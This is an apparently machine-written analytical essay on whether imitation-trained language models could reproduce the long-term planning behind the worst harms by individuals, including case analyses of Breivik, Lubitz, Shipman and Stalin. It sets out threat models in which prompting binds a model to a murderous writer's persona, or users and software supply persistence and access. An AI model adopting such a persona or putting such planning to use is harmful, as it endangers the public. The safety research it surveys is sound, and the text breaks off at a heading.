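# Whether imitation learners reproduce the sustained agency behind the worst human harms

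## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour, such as a driver's steering, a translator's sentences or the text that millions of people have put on the web. It matters in AI safety because of the argument that a system that only copies people should do nothing that people would not do, and so should be no more dangerous than they are. By the same argument, a system that learned from a great many people should be no more dangerous than the worst of them.

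That limit is high, because some individuals have killed large numbers of people, and the gravest of their attacks often took months or years of planning, adaptation and persistence. People disagree about whether a copy could reach it. Some think it could not, because copying captures what people do but not their capacity to hold on to a purpose and learn what it requires. Others think a good enough copy of a determined planner already contains the planning. A third view is that the imitator does not need persistence of its own, because ordinary software around the model, or a human user, can keep it going.

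### Copying people and chasing results

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes imitation learning as an agent learning to do a task from data that an expert provides about its behaviour. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a 2025 article in *AI Magazine*, describe the training step for a neural network. The network takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each available action. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make the action the person took slightly more probable.

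The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. A network that gave the recorded action a probability of 1/4 incurs a penalty of about 1.39, and one that gave it 9/10 incurs about 0.11. Over many such steps the network learns a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Training never checks whether the action turned out well.

Language models fit this description closely. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that each new token becomes part of the next situation, and that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty is then the same as ordinary next-token prediction. A base model, meaning a language model with no training beyond this, is therefore an imitator of writers. It remains one after further training on example answers,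 called "supervised fine-tuning", and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts both phases as mainly imitation. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already pointed out that imitation is common, since image recognisers copy the people who labelled the images and transcription systems copy transcribers.

Reinforcement learning instead scores what the system does and strengthens the actions that led to a high score, whether or not a person would have taken them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, explains the reason for using it with the example of a model that has to decide when to search for more information. Developers could show the model more examples of searching twice, but the right moment to search again depends on the question, the results so far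 and what the model already knows, and no set of examples covers every case. A perfect imitator also can only match its demonstrator. Training on a score for success removes that limit, but it also removes the pressure to act as a person would. Cohen and Hutter locate the danger in long-term planners that developers train for competence rather than likeness to people.

Today's leading models have had both kinds of training. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), developers such as Anthropic first train a model to predict text, then reinforce the responses they prefer. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) classes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base policy. It also shows that this penalty stops reliably controlling an advanced agent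 when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of some trusted policy. Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary leaves open whether longer and more intensive post-training will make AIs less like the characters they learned from.

Tests of base models and of systems that learned from demonstrations alone bear directly on the question. A leading assistant's success or failure at a long task is not evidence about what a pure imitator could do. Even the direct tests have to be read in light of who the demonstrator was, because a system that copies a reinforcement learner's output is also an imitator, but its limit is set by what that learner does.

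### Where the limit lies

Christiano set out the safety case for copying in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. He imagined a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plot to seize the world unless the user would do so in its place.

He did not think that guarantee would hold for real systems. In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise lets the pile collapse. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can drop them almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot then imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person never succeeds that slowly. The robot does only what the person sometimes does, but it fails in every trial instead of one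 in twenty, so limiting a learner to the kinds of acts a person performs does not limit how often it performs them.

Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from a person on both counts, while training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from people. They treat this as a strong presumption against such an outcome and rebut six objections, including one about the means-end reasoning that an imitator might need to simulate people.

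The historical premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody may have taken control of humanity because hardly anyone wants to, or because nobody could. If nobody could, the record is a poor guide to what a copy of a power-hungry person would do with abilities that no person ever had. The argument is stronger for an imitator whose abilities stay within the human range, but even then it covers only what no human has done. People have committed massacres, so an imitator could plan one and still accurately imitate some people.

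Training on many people moves the limit because a language model learns to predict them as individuals and does not blend them into an average person. Its training text comes from an enormous number of writers, some of them vile. The book website If Anyone Builds It, in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, likens the task to that of an actress who must learn to predict each of the drunks in one particular bar. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), inferring the speaker can make text easier to predict, because traits, values and style persist across one speaker's documents.

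Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write human text as a mixture over writers, which a well-trained base model approximates. With a sum in place of their integral:

$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(u \mid c, z)\; p(z \mid c)$$

Here *c* is the text so far, *u* is the continuation, and *z* is the state of the writer, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The last factor describes who is probably writing. It is spread over many people after a bland opening, but concentrates on one sort of person after an opening that only that sort would have written. Kang and colleagues call this binding, and find that a short sample of someone's dialogue can be enough to cause it. An imitator of a million people, one of whom is murderous, is therefore harmless in nearly every conversation but writes as the murderous person would when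 given the right prompt, rather than being slightly murderous all the time.

The worst-human bound is the claim that an imitator does nothing worse than the worst person it learned from would do. How well it holds for real systems depends on how accurately they imitate people. Base models imitate people very well over a single turn of conversation. Kang and colleagues compared base models' continuations with what people had written on Reddit and in two collections of chatbot logs. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity measure where 1 means the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. Versions with assistant training scored substantially lower.

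The same researchers report that models struggle to "unknow" things, which loosens the bound. When a prompt has them speak as someone with little education, they still use what they learned from Wikipedia and books. A copy of a murderous writer could therefore combine that writer's intentions with knowledge the writer never had, and no single person in the training data would match that combination.

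Even if the bound held exactly, it would still be only an upper bound. The argument so far doesn't show that an imitator can do everything its worst demonstrator could.

### A proved version of the bound

The formal work on imitation is one-sided in the same way. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that starts out ignorant, learns while it acts and cannot reset its environment after a mistake. It keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator, weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices, and shortlists the most probable. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to that action. The remaining probability, which is larger when the shortlisted models disagree more, is the chance that the imitator hands the choice back to the demonstrator.

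In a toy experiment, the imitator stood in for a travel agent with three clients who would quit if the restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it consulted the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The main guarantee is that an event which would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout stays unlikely with the imitator. Let *p* be the probability of some bad event within *t* steps under the demonstrator. Let *q* be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true demonstrator stays on the shortlist. Then

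$$q \;\le\; \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27\,p} \;-\; 3\log\log\!\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

where *s* is the number of available actions times (24/*w* + 12)/α³. The quantity *w* is the weight that the imitator gave to the true demonstrator at the outset, and α is the threshold for the shortlist. As *p* shrinks towards zero, the ceiling on *q* shrinks too, but extremely slowly. Take a hundred steps, two available actions, *w* = 1/2, α = 1/20 and natural logarithms. The right-hand side drops below 1, and so begins to exclude anything, only when *p* is smaller than about one in 10⁹²³. There is also a chance of up to α/*w*, one in ten with these numbers, that the true demonstrator falls off the shortlist and the guarantee lapses. It is a result about what is possible in principle, and nobody should read a safety margin for a real system out of it.

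Its conditions are also demanding. The true demonstrator must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. Someone must set α well below *w* without knowing *w*. The environment must respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The demonstrator must also remain available for queries indefinitely, though they become less frequent. A base model fails this last condition because the people who wrote its training text are not available to answer queries. It produces a continuation even when its prediction of what a writer would say next is uncertain.

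For the question of sustained harm, the direction of the result matters more than its size. Cohen and colleagues observe that there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would. An imitator that never completed a three-year plan would satisfy the theorem even if its demonstrator regularly completed such plans. The theorem also doesn't rule out the imitator doing whatever the demonstrator is fairly likely to do, which includes some terrible things if the demonstrator is a crowd with murderers in it.

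### From minutes to years

An invented example illustrates how much room there may be below the limit. Suppose one writer in a million is murderous, all writers contribute equally to the training text, and a perfect imitator of the whole crowd produces a billion conversations from neutral prompts. About a thousand of those conversations will be in the manner of a murderous writer. If each lasts ten minutes, they total about 167 hours, or one week, whereas a three-year campaign spans more than 26,000 hours.

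They do not add up to even a week's work, because none of them continues from another. Suppose a plan needs just two consecutive sessions from the murderous writer, and each session draws its writer afresh. The chance is then one in a trillion for each pair of sessions, so half a billion pairs would yield an expected 0.0005 such runs. This obstacle depends entirely on the neutral prompts and the fresh draws. A user can remove it at once by prompting for the murderous writer every time, or by saving notes from one session and feeding them into the next. It would be harder for the user to fix an imitator that cannot make good use of the extra time.

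The training data give some reason to suspect one. As Kang and colleagues point out, most recorded dialogue is short or asynchronous, and records that follow one person over months or years, such as online diaries, are the exception. The data also consist of what people write, not what they do. People often write about what they have done and what they intend to do, but many of those intentions come to nothing. The data can therefore contain thousands of resolutions and record the outcomes of very few.

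Sustained agency means keeping one goal over a long time while planning for it, adapting to setbacks and learning what it requires. An imitator might have some of these abilities and lack others, so they need separate treatment. The horizon is the length of time, or the number of steps, over which actions must fit together to reach a goal. Each ability becomes harder to exercise as the horizon grows.

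Keeping a goal means acting on the same aim on day 400 as on day 1. Kang and colleagues report that base models can lose part of a speaker's internal state over long contexts, which is the same kind of failure on a far smaller scale. Planning means working out, before acting, which steps lead to the aim and in what order. An imitator has plenty of written plans to copy, but it is harder to tell from the text alone whether it can produce a sound plan for a situation that none of those writers faced.

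Adapting is easy to confuse with learning. A traveller who finds the road closed and takes another one adapts with skills she already has, but if she finds that there is no road and spends the winter learning to sail, she has learned. Long projects tend to require both, because people seldom know at the start everything their goal will require. The difference is sharp for language models. Most work with frozen weights, which are parameters that no longer change once training has ended. Such a model can still adapt to what is in its context window, the text it can take into account when it produces its next output. Continual learning, a lasting change in what a system knows and can do that happens while it works, would require something more.

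## How much planning lies behind the worst harms by individuals

The dispute over imitators rests on the assumption that the worst harms by individuals take months or years of coherent effort. If that were wrong, an imitator without sustained agency could still do great harm, so it would matter less whether imitation reproduces that agency. The human record supports the assumption for large attacks by people who start with no special skill or access. But most lone attackers plan crudely and learn little, and some of the worst killers needed only about a week of planning or repeated one short act for years.

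### The ordinary lone attacker

In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) coded 198 variables for 55 people in Europe and North America, from cases up to 2015. All had carried out a terrorist attack alone or were far into preparing one when police arrested them. Planning here means choosing a target and working out how to attack it, while preparation means the practical work, mostly getting hold of weapons. At least 71 percent of the attackers did some planning, and only 11 percent acted on the spur of the moment.

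Much of this planning was rudimentary. Schuurman and colleagues confirmed that 38 percent had scouted a target and that 35 percent had taken firearms training, although they had no information on either point for 29 percent of the cases. Only 13 percent looked for extra money. Limited skill may be one reason lone attackers kill fewer people than groups do. Earlier research that the study cites found about 0.62 deaths per attack for lone attackers and 1.60 for groups.

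The attackers were also bad at keeping secrets. Some 86 percent told other people about their extremist convictions and 26 percent revealed a specific intention, while only 26 percent took any steps to keep the plot secret. An accurate imitation of the typical lone attacker would therefore learn little and reveal too much to others.

The dates are harder to interpret because, taken literally, they put the start of preparation well over a year before the intent to attack. *Background and Preparatory Behaviours of Right-Wing Extremist Lone Actors* (Bouhana, Corner and colleagues, 2018) gives averages for almost the same sample, enlarged to 57 people. On average, the attackers started preparing 47 months before the attack or arrest, formed the intent about 30 months before it and started planning 11 months before it.

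Part of the explanation is probably that the averages rest on different cases, because the researchers often could not date every stage. Schuurman and colleagues also found that the unusually early dates for firearms and military training came mainly from a few people with a military background. They think many attackers gather the means before deciding what to do with them. An early start is weak evidence of effort, since someone who bought a rifle four years ago and made up his mind last week may count as having prepared for four years.

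*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who attacked in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Active shooters is the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)'s term for people who set out to kill with a gun in a populated place. The FBI study's best-known figure is that 77 percent planned for a week or longer, which is 26 of the 34 shooters whose planning time the researchers could establish. The study also found that 46 percent spent a week or longer preparing, which here means only obtaining the means for the attack. That is 21 shooters, which implies that the preparation time was known for about 46.

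Four active shooters did all their planning and preparing within 24 hours, while two thirds planned for at least a month, according to Security Magazine's *FBI Report Details Commonalities Among Active Shooters*.

Many of the shooters could plan quickly because they already had most of what they needed. About 73 percent had a known connection to the place they attacked, often a school or a workplace, and 35 percent used a gun they seem to have already owned for other reasons. Silver and colleagues found that shooters with no connection to the site, who hadn't come to know it in daily life, were more likely to scout it and read up on it.

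A 2019 FBI study, summarised on the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* page, covers 52 lone terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, 33 of the attacks killed a total of 258 people. Almost four in five attackers chose targets with little or no security. In a quarter of the cases, at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation. Bystanders had voiced concern about the attacker's behaviour in every case, according to Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*.

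Some people do work in secret for years towards a catastrophe, though nothing above describes them. Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, who reviewed 109 sources on lone-actor terrorism in 2021, list the variety among attackers as one of the field's main themes, and an average over such a mixed group hides its extremes.

### Breivik's project

Schuurman and colleagues argue that the popular picture of the lone terrorist comes from exceptional cases like Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011. Breivik's case is unusually well documented, because a court tested his story and researchers could draw on 220 hours of interviews with him.

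Breivik said he attended the founding meeting of a militant order in London in 2002, which would mean his project began about nine years before the attacks. Prosecutors did not believe the meeting took place, and they dated his decision to attack to 2009 or possibly 2010. He made every purchase connected with the attacks between April 2010 and July 2011, about fifteen months. Jacob Aasland Ravndal, a terrorism researcher who attended the trial, described the evidence in a 2012 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

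Other accounts describe a longer project. Feldman (2015), in a review of *The Dynamics of a Terrorist Targeting Process*, describes preparations that developed over several years, beginning with an internet business and heavy computer gaming. Breivik later spent money from the business on the attacks, but that does not show that he earned it for that purpose. Ravndal points out that the first two parts of the political tract Breivik compiled hardly mention armed revolution, and that his own passages in them consider several kinds of non-violent resistance. Breivik had held extremist views for years, but his plan to kill people was probably between one and two years old at the time of the attacks.

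Sticking to that plan took deliberate work. Breivik told the court that he had systematically trained himself to suppress his emotions, and when his savings ran out in April 2011 he carried on with credit cards. His mother also supported him unwittingly. He had moved back in with her in 2006, and she paid the rent, cooked and did his laundry, according to a profile Ravndal wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center before the trial.

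He adapted repeatedly. He turned to violence after newspapers had rejected his articles and a writer he admired had refused to work with him. His first attempt to get weapons, on a trip abroad, failed, and he lost his motivation for a time, until he found an easier way to get them at home. He missed two dates in April 2011 when he had hoped to strike. When he ran short of time and money, he cut the plan down and redesigned the second attack to suit what he had left.

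His choice of targets shows the same thing. The police researchers Cato Hemmingby and Tore Bjørgo found, in *Terrorist Target Selection* (2018), that he considered more than 65 targets, made concrete plans for about a third of them and attacked two. According to Feldman, he changed his mind many times and had settled on his targets only by June 2011, the month before the attacks. A copy of his plan from a year earlier would therefore not have matched what he did.

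Breivik also learned things he could not have known at the outset. Feldman says he had little experience of shooting and no knowledge of explosives. Breivik told the court that none of the published instructions he had collected would work in his circumstances, so he combined several and experimented until he had a solution. Ravndal warns that Breivik tends to exaggerate numbers, but the result supports Breivik's main point. He did more than adapt using skills he already had, because no single text contained the answer he needed.

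Breivik's planning was still mediocre. On the day of the attacks he started hours later than planned, partly because he slept late and then took longer than expected to set up a computer. By then many people had left work at the government offices he attacked first. Schuurman and colleagues portray him as patient and careful not to give himself away, but Ravndal's earlier profile describes two incidents that fit this portrait less well. A year before the attacks, staff threw him out of an Oslo bar and he reportedly shouted that he would soon be famous. In March 2011 he apparently telephoned the Norwegian ministries' switchboard and threatened to kill. Staff logged the call as an empty threat and did not pass it on to the security police.

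Breivik's fifteen months of sustained agency therefore included a failed trip, missed deadlines and at least two serious indiscretions. The project survived because he noticed most of his practical failures in time to address them, and because nobody acted on his indiscretions. A system could make errors and still carry out such a project, but it would have to recover from them.

### Positions of trust and repeated acts

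On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, deliberately crashed it in the French Alps. He killed himself and 149 other people, almost twice as many as Breivik killed. According to the French air accident investigators' 2016 report, the fatal descent lasted about ten minutes, and Lubitz had briefly rehearsed it on another flight earlier that day. German prosecutors found related internet searches from the week before.

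That is real planning, but it covers only days. Lubitz faced few obstacles that would have forced him to change the plan, and he had nothing new to learn because he had spent years training to fly for ordinary reasons. He had also hidden his mental illness from his employer, which let him keep flying. Breivik had to spend over a year building up the ability to kill many people, whereas Lubitz already had it through his job and only had to make the decision and settle a few details.

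The English family doctor Harold Shipman killed more people than either of them. The public inquiry under Dame Janet Smith concluded in 2002 that he had murdered 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, about nine a year, and found real suspicion that he had killed 45 more. This was in a sense the longest campaign of all, but hardly anything connected one killing with the next. He carried out each one quickly during ordinary medical work, using skills he had learned to treat people.

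Shipman did need to remain willing to kill and to keep hiding it, for example by falsifying medical records. Beyond that, he relied largely on his patients' trust and his standing as a doctor. He was bad at more elaborate schemes, and his exposure in 1998 began when he crudely forged a patient's will.

An imitator's unconnected conversations do not amount to a long project, but harmful acts repeated across them still add up. Suppose a system with no memory between encounters behaves as Shipman did in one of every hundred. Over 10,000 encounters, it would do harm about 100 times. Its lack of memory would probably get it caught sooner than Shipman, who could keep his story consistent, but would not prevent the harm it did before then.

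### Rulers and their institutions

The largest death tolls attributed to individuals are those of rulers. The Soviet security police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, at the height of Stalin's Great Terror. Stalin and his closest colleagues approved 383 lists containing more than 40,000 names. Most of the other victims came under quotas they set for how many people each region should shoot or imprison, and regional officials regularly asked for higher quotas.

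Stalin maintained the aim, while thousands of other people worked out whom to arrest, dealt with the practical obstacles and got faster with practice. The executions continued even on days when he didn't think about them. The Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, likewise depended on ministries, railways, police forces and armies. No one person could have planned or carried out all of it.

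Dictators who caused millions of deaths did so together with a state, so including a dictator in the training data does not by itself raise the worst-human bound to millions of deaths. A perfect copy of Stalin's own conduct, without a party or a police force to receive his orders, would give orders that nobody carried out. The copy becomes dangerous on that scale only if it has people or machines to act for it, or a human user who supplies the missing persistence.

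Rulers need sustained agency to gain and keep power. Stalin spent years outmanoeuvring rivals before the Terror and had to change course many times. A ruler who inherits a working state can skip much of that, just as Lubitz's job already gave him access to an aircraft.

### Whether deadlier attacks took longer to prepare

If persistence turns an ordinary killer into a catastrophic one, longer preparation should go with more deaths. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) seems at first to support this. It compares 23 attackers who had firm roots in extremist circles with ten erratic attackers who had stayed on the fringes. On average, the rooted attackers formed the intent 30 months before the attack, started planning 10 months before and started preparing 48 months before, and they killed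 10.3 people each. For the erratic attackers, the averages were 16, 4 and 4 months, and 2 deaths each.

Most of that gap comes from Timothy McVeigh, a member of the rooted group whose 1995 bombing in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. Lindekilde and colleagues averaged over people who had carried out an attack. If that means the 18 in the rooted group whose attacks went ahead or failed in the attempt, those 18 killed about 185 people in total. The 17 other than McVeigh then killed an average of about one person each, fewer than the erratic attackers did. Lindekilde and colleagues warn that McVeigh and another bomber, Eric Rudolph, heavily influence the figures, and they ran no significance test because the sample was too small.

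Kaczynski is a counterexample from the same kind of crime. He kept up a bombing campaign from 1978 to 1995, learned as he went and evaded one of the largest manhunts in the FBI's history. He killed three people, while Lubitz killed about fifty times as many after roughly a week of planning.

Comparisons between groups and individuals fit the expectation better. Schuurman and colleagues cite research on 476 terrorist incidents in the United States in which groups took three times as many preparatory steps as lone actors. Groups also kill more people per attack, but they have more people and money, so we can't attribute the extra deaths to preparation alone.

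The way researchers choose their cases could even produce a link between planning and deaths where none exists. Mass killings lead to long investigations, which turn up more planning. Silver and colleagues kept only shootings with detailed police files and left out those that looked spontaneous. The 63 they kept killed more people on average than the 97 they left out. Schuurman and colleagues ranked most of their candidates by how much was known about the planning and kept the best documented. An attacker who plans little leaves little to document, so their 71 percent is probably higher than the share among all lone attackers.

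Failed, foiled and abandoned plots are a bigger gap. Bouhana and colleagues note that the media under-report failed and foiled attacks. When someone plans for a year and then gives up, usually nobody records it. Long plots are probably over-represented among these missing cases because, as Lindekilde and colleagues point out, they give the police more time to discover them. The plotter also has more time to give up.

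An invented rate shows how much could be missing. Suppose that each month every surviving plot has a 5 percent chance of ending, through discovery or a change of heart. The shares still going after 15 and after 48 months are

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{48} \approx 0.09$$

About twelve people would have to begin a four-year plot for one to finish it, and a list of completed attacks would include only that one. Such a list is weak evidence of how often people who try to sustain a project for years succeed, and it makes long plans look more reliable than they are.

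### Which harms need all four parts

The evidence does not support a general rule that deadlier acts take longer to prepare. Long preparation matters most when one person has to build both the ability and the access from nothing, while hiding the work from people who would intervene. Breivik was in that position and needed all four parts of sustained agency. Without the experiments he would have lacked the means for his first attack, and without the ability to replan he would probably have stopped when his trip abroad failed. Kaczynski also needed all four, though he killed far fewer people.

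A shooting at a familiar workplace with a gun already in the house requires much less, only a rough plan and an aim that lasts some days or weeks. Lubitz needed about the same. Shipman needed an aim that lasted for decades, but hardly any planning that carried over from one killing to the next. A ruler with a functioning state has to keep an aim and stay in power, but can leave most of the planning, adapting and learning to others.

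An imitator without Breivik's persistence could therefore still do some of the worst things individuals have done, if it copied someone such as Lubitz or Shipman and already had the necessary access. Both men trained for years to get their access, but a company can give software access to its systems in an afternoon.

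## The view that imitation copies conduct but not the learning behind it

Breivik lacked some of the skills his project needed at first and learned them along the way. The strongest doubts about imitators concern this kind of learning. A sceptic can accept that a copy reproduces how a person talks, reasons and acts today, but deny that it reproduces how a year of work changes that person.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the fullest case for this view in March 2026, in the essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Most current AI systems lack continual learning by default. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that a language model that has discussed a topic with someone remembers nothing of it in the next conversation. Byrnes is concerned with knowledge, by which he means new ways of understanding the world that make further understanding possible.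 He thinks many people mistake the problem for one of lost information, which longer context windows or better notes would solve. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert at 35.

### A frozen copy of a learner

Byrnes starts with systems that clearly learn, such as a network that learns an Atari game by reinforcement learning. The network has one procedure for choosing its next move and another for permanently changing its weights so that later moves are better. It can start from random weights and reach expert play without an expert to copy, because each change builds on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks learning in the human brain belongs to the same broad class.

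Suppose an imitator watches such a network improve at the game Breakout over a million rounds of training, and learns to predict each move as a base model learns to predict text. Its developers then freeze its weights and have it play by producing the most likely next move. Byrnes says the imitator would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point where it played far better than anything it had seen.

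The original network improved by changing its weights. The copy can no longer do that, so it has to get the same effect from its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes an input. To play as the original would have played after another million updates, it must compute the effect of those updates, each of which depends on the one before. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to do this is to run the updates. A system that ran them would be learning from the game and no longer just imitating.

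He does not claim this is impossible in principle. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable process that could have produced the data, would eventually find the learning algorithm and run it, but it needs unlimited computing power. Language models are transformers, a kind of network that passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Training can only pick the best match that such a stack can compute, and that match may be poor.

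This suggests the objection that the limit comes from the transformer rather than from imitation. In one pass, a transformer can carry out only about as many dependent steps as it has layers, however long its input. A model with a hundred layers cannot work through a million successive updates in one pass, whether it learned by imitation or by reinforcement. A recurrent network does not have this limit, because it carries an internal state forward and revises it at every step. Byrnes accepts that a large enough recurrent state could in principle hold another learner's weights and update them, but he doubts that training would find this solution or that it could run without an enormous amount of extra computation. The objection still seems right about the source of the limit he describes most precisely, which makes his conclusion less secure for imitators with other architectures.

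### Whether notes can stand in for learning

Even a transformer can carry a computation across many passes, because each token its last layers produce becomes input to its first layers on the next pass. Ten thousand tokens of written reasoning through a hundred layers allow up to a million dependent steps. Byrnes knows this and holds that ten thousand passes don't change his argument.

One reason to take Byrnes seriously is that each token of text carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess and shogi, learns with a network that Byrnes puts at 30 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, writing them all out once would take nearly 29 million tokens. An imitator that relies on notes therefore has to summarise what it has learned, and the summary helps only if the reader can understand it.

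To test this, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text without linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking questions that the books do not answer directly. He predicts that the model will fail, because a reader cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. A student with the same books would struggle for weeks, but her brain would change as she studied, and by the fourth week she would understand sentences that were gibberish in the first. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and any notes it writes are just more text that it must interpret with those weights. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notes back to her earlier self, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn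 the material.

The best reply is that a model can write explanations tailored to itself. After working out what a matrix does, it could explain the idea in a few plain sentences. Its early layers could turn those sentences into a compact representation that every later token can use. Stored activations would then partly substitute for weight changes. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing such explanations and for noticing when one has failed to help. But a defender of this reply concedes that current models are bad at this, and that it is unclear whether text prediction alone would ever build the necessary mechanisms. This makes the reply much weaker for a pure imitator, which learns only from text prediction.

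Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Everyday experience with notes is mixed. According to *When Memories Get Good*, the notes that coding models leave for later sessions already work reasonably well, but current models are not very good at writing or using them. Writing useful notes is hard because the model has to predict what information a new session will lack.

Longer contexts would reduce the need for summaries, though perhaps by less than expected. If the thinking behind a project ran at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day, it would produce roughly 96,000 tokens a day. A context window of a million tokens would hold a little over ten days, and Breivik's fifteen months would fill about 44 windows. Most of the thinking would not be worth keeping, but someone or something would still have to decide what to keep, often before it is clear what the project will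 need.

### The climb from 2500 to 3500

Byrnes's other thought experiment comes from an argument about whether a sufficiently good imitation of a human would also learn as humans do. AlphaZero improves by playing against itself. It searches ahead from each position, running its network thousands of times, and uses the results of the games to adjust the network's weights. Suppose its developers stop training the chess version at an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. They train a transformer on the full record of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2500, freeze the transformer's weights, and ask it to continue improving to 3500 with no further training.

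The Elo system converts a gap in ratings into an expected score. For the weaker of two players 1000 points apart it is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{1000/400}} \approx 0.003$$

or about one point in 317 games. The transformer would have to discover most of what separates those players, and none of it is in the record. Byrnes feels very strongly that it could not, and he puts this climb in the same category as a person's progress from a confused grasp of some new field to real expertise.

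One answer is to have a language model write out the search as text. A Go board with an estimated value for every point takes a few hundred tokens, so a window of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 boards. The model could list promising moves, write down the resulting boards, evaluate them and correct its estimate of the first board. Each step seems within the ability of current models. The proposal then trains the model on its corrected estimates, and without that training the gains are lost when the text leaves the window. Byrnes had few objections to the proposal because it updates the weights.

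Another answer is that weights must change, but imitation could teach a system how to change them. The builders would supply a learner able to modify itself, and training on human behaviour would tune it until it learned as people do. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle if someone had already written down a family of learning algorithms that includes the human one. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can build such a starting point, which a thought experiment cannot settle.

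### Training on the record of someone learning

There is an experiment that seems to do what Byrnes says cannot be done. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learners from their first clumsy attempts until they had mastered a task. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from everything that came before it. The penalty is the one used in behaviour cloning, applied to whole histories of learning:

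$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \,\middle|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here *n* indexes the tasks and *t* the steps, *a* is the learner's action, *o* is its observation, and *h* is its history of observations, actions and rewards up to that step. Because the learner keeps improving, predicting its next action well means predicting the improvement too.

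One of the tasks was a dark room laid out as a nine-by-nine grid. The agent knew its own position but not the goal's, which it could discover only by reaching the goal and receiving a reward. After training on 2,000 learning histories, the transformer faced new goals with its weights frozen. It did badly at first and improved from one attempt to the next until its play was nearly optimal. It needed two to four earlier attempts in its context to do this well. A harder version had an invisible key and an invisible door, with 6,561 possible combinations of positions. The transformer had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and still did nearly as well as possible on the rest.

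Sam Marks argued in *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* that a much simpler explanation is enough. The goal in the dark room stays in the same place between attempts, so an agent can solve every version of the task by returning to the spot where an earlier attempt was rewarded, or wandering if none was. An agent that had learned this rule would appear to be learning, but the rule would be useless for any other kind of problem.

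Byrnes relies on this criticism and extends it to later work of the same kind. He compares the imitator to someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game boss and then beats it in two. That person has learned how to beat the boss, but may have learned nothing about how to learn. He proposes a cleaner test, in which researchers cut off the records well before the teacher has finished improving and check whether the imitator keeps improving past that point. Laskin and colleagues trained on records of learners that had run until they mastered their tasks, so their results can't show whether it would.

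Marks's rule probably explains the dark room, but a result from a game with ten levers is a little harder to dismiss. The reward was under odd-numbered levers 95 percent of the time during training and under even-numbered ones 95 percent of the time in the test. The transformer still found the good levers almost as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it had learned a way of exploring that did not depend on where the rewards had been in training. An imitation learner can evidently acquire a narrow kind of trial and error, but that is far from learning in which each discovery makes the next one possible.

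### What people leave out of the record

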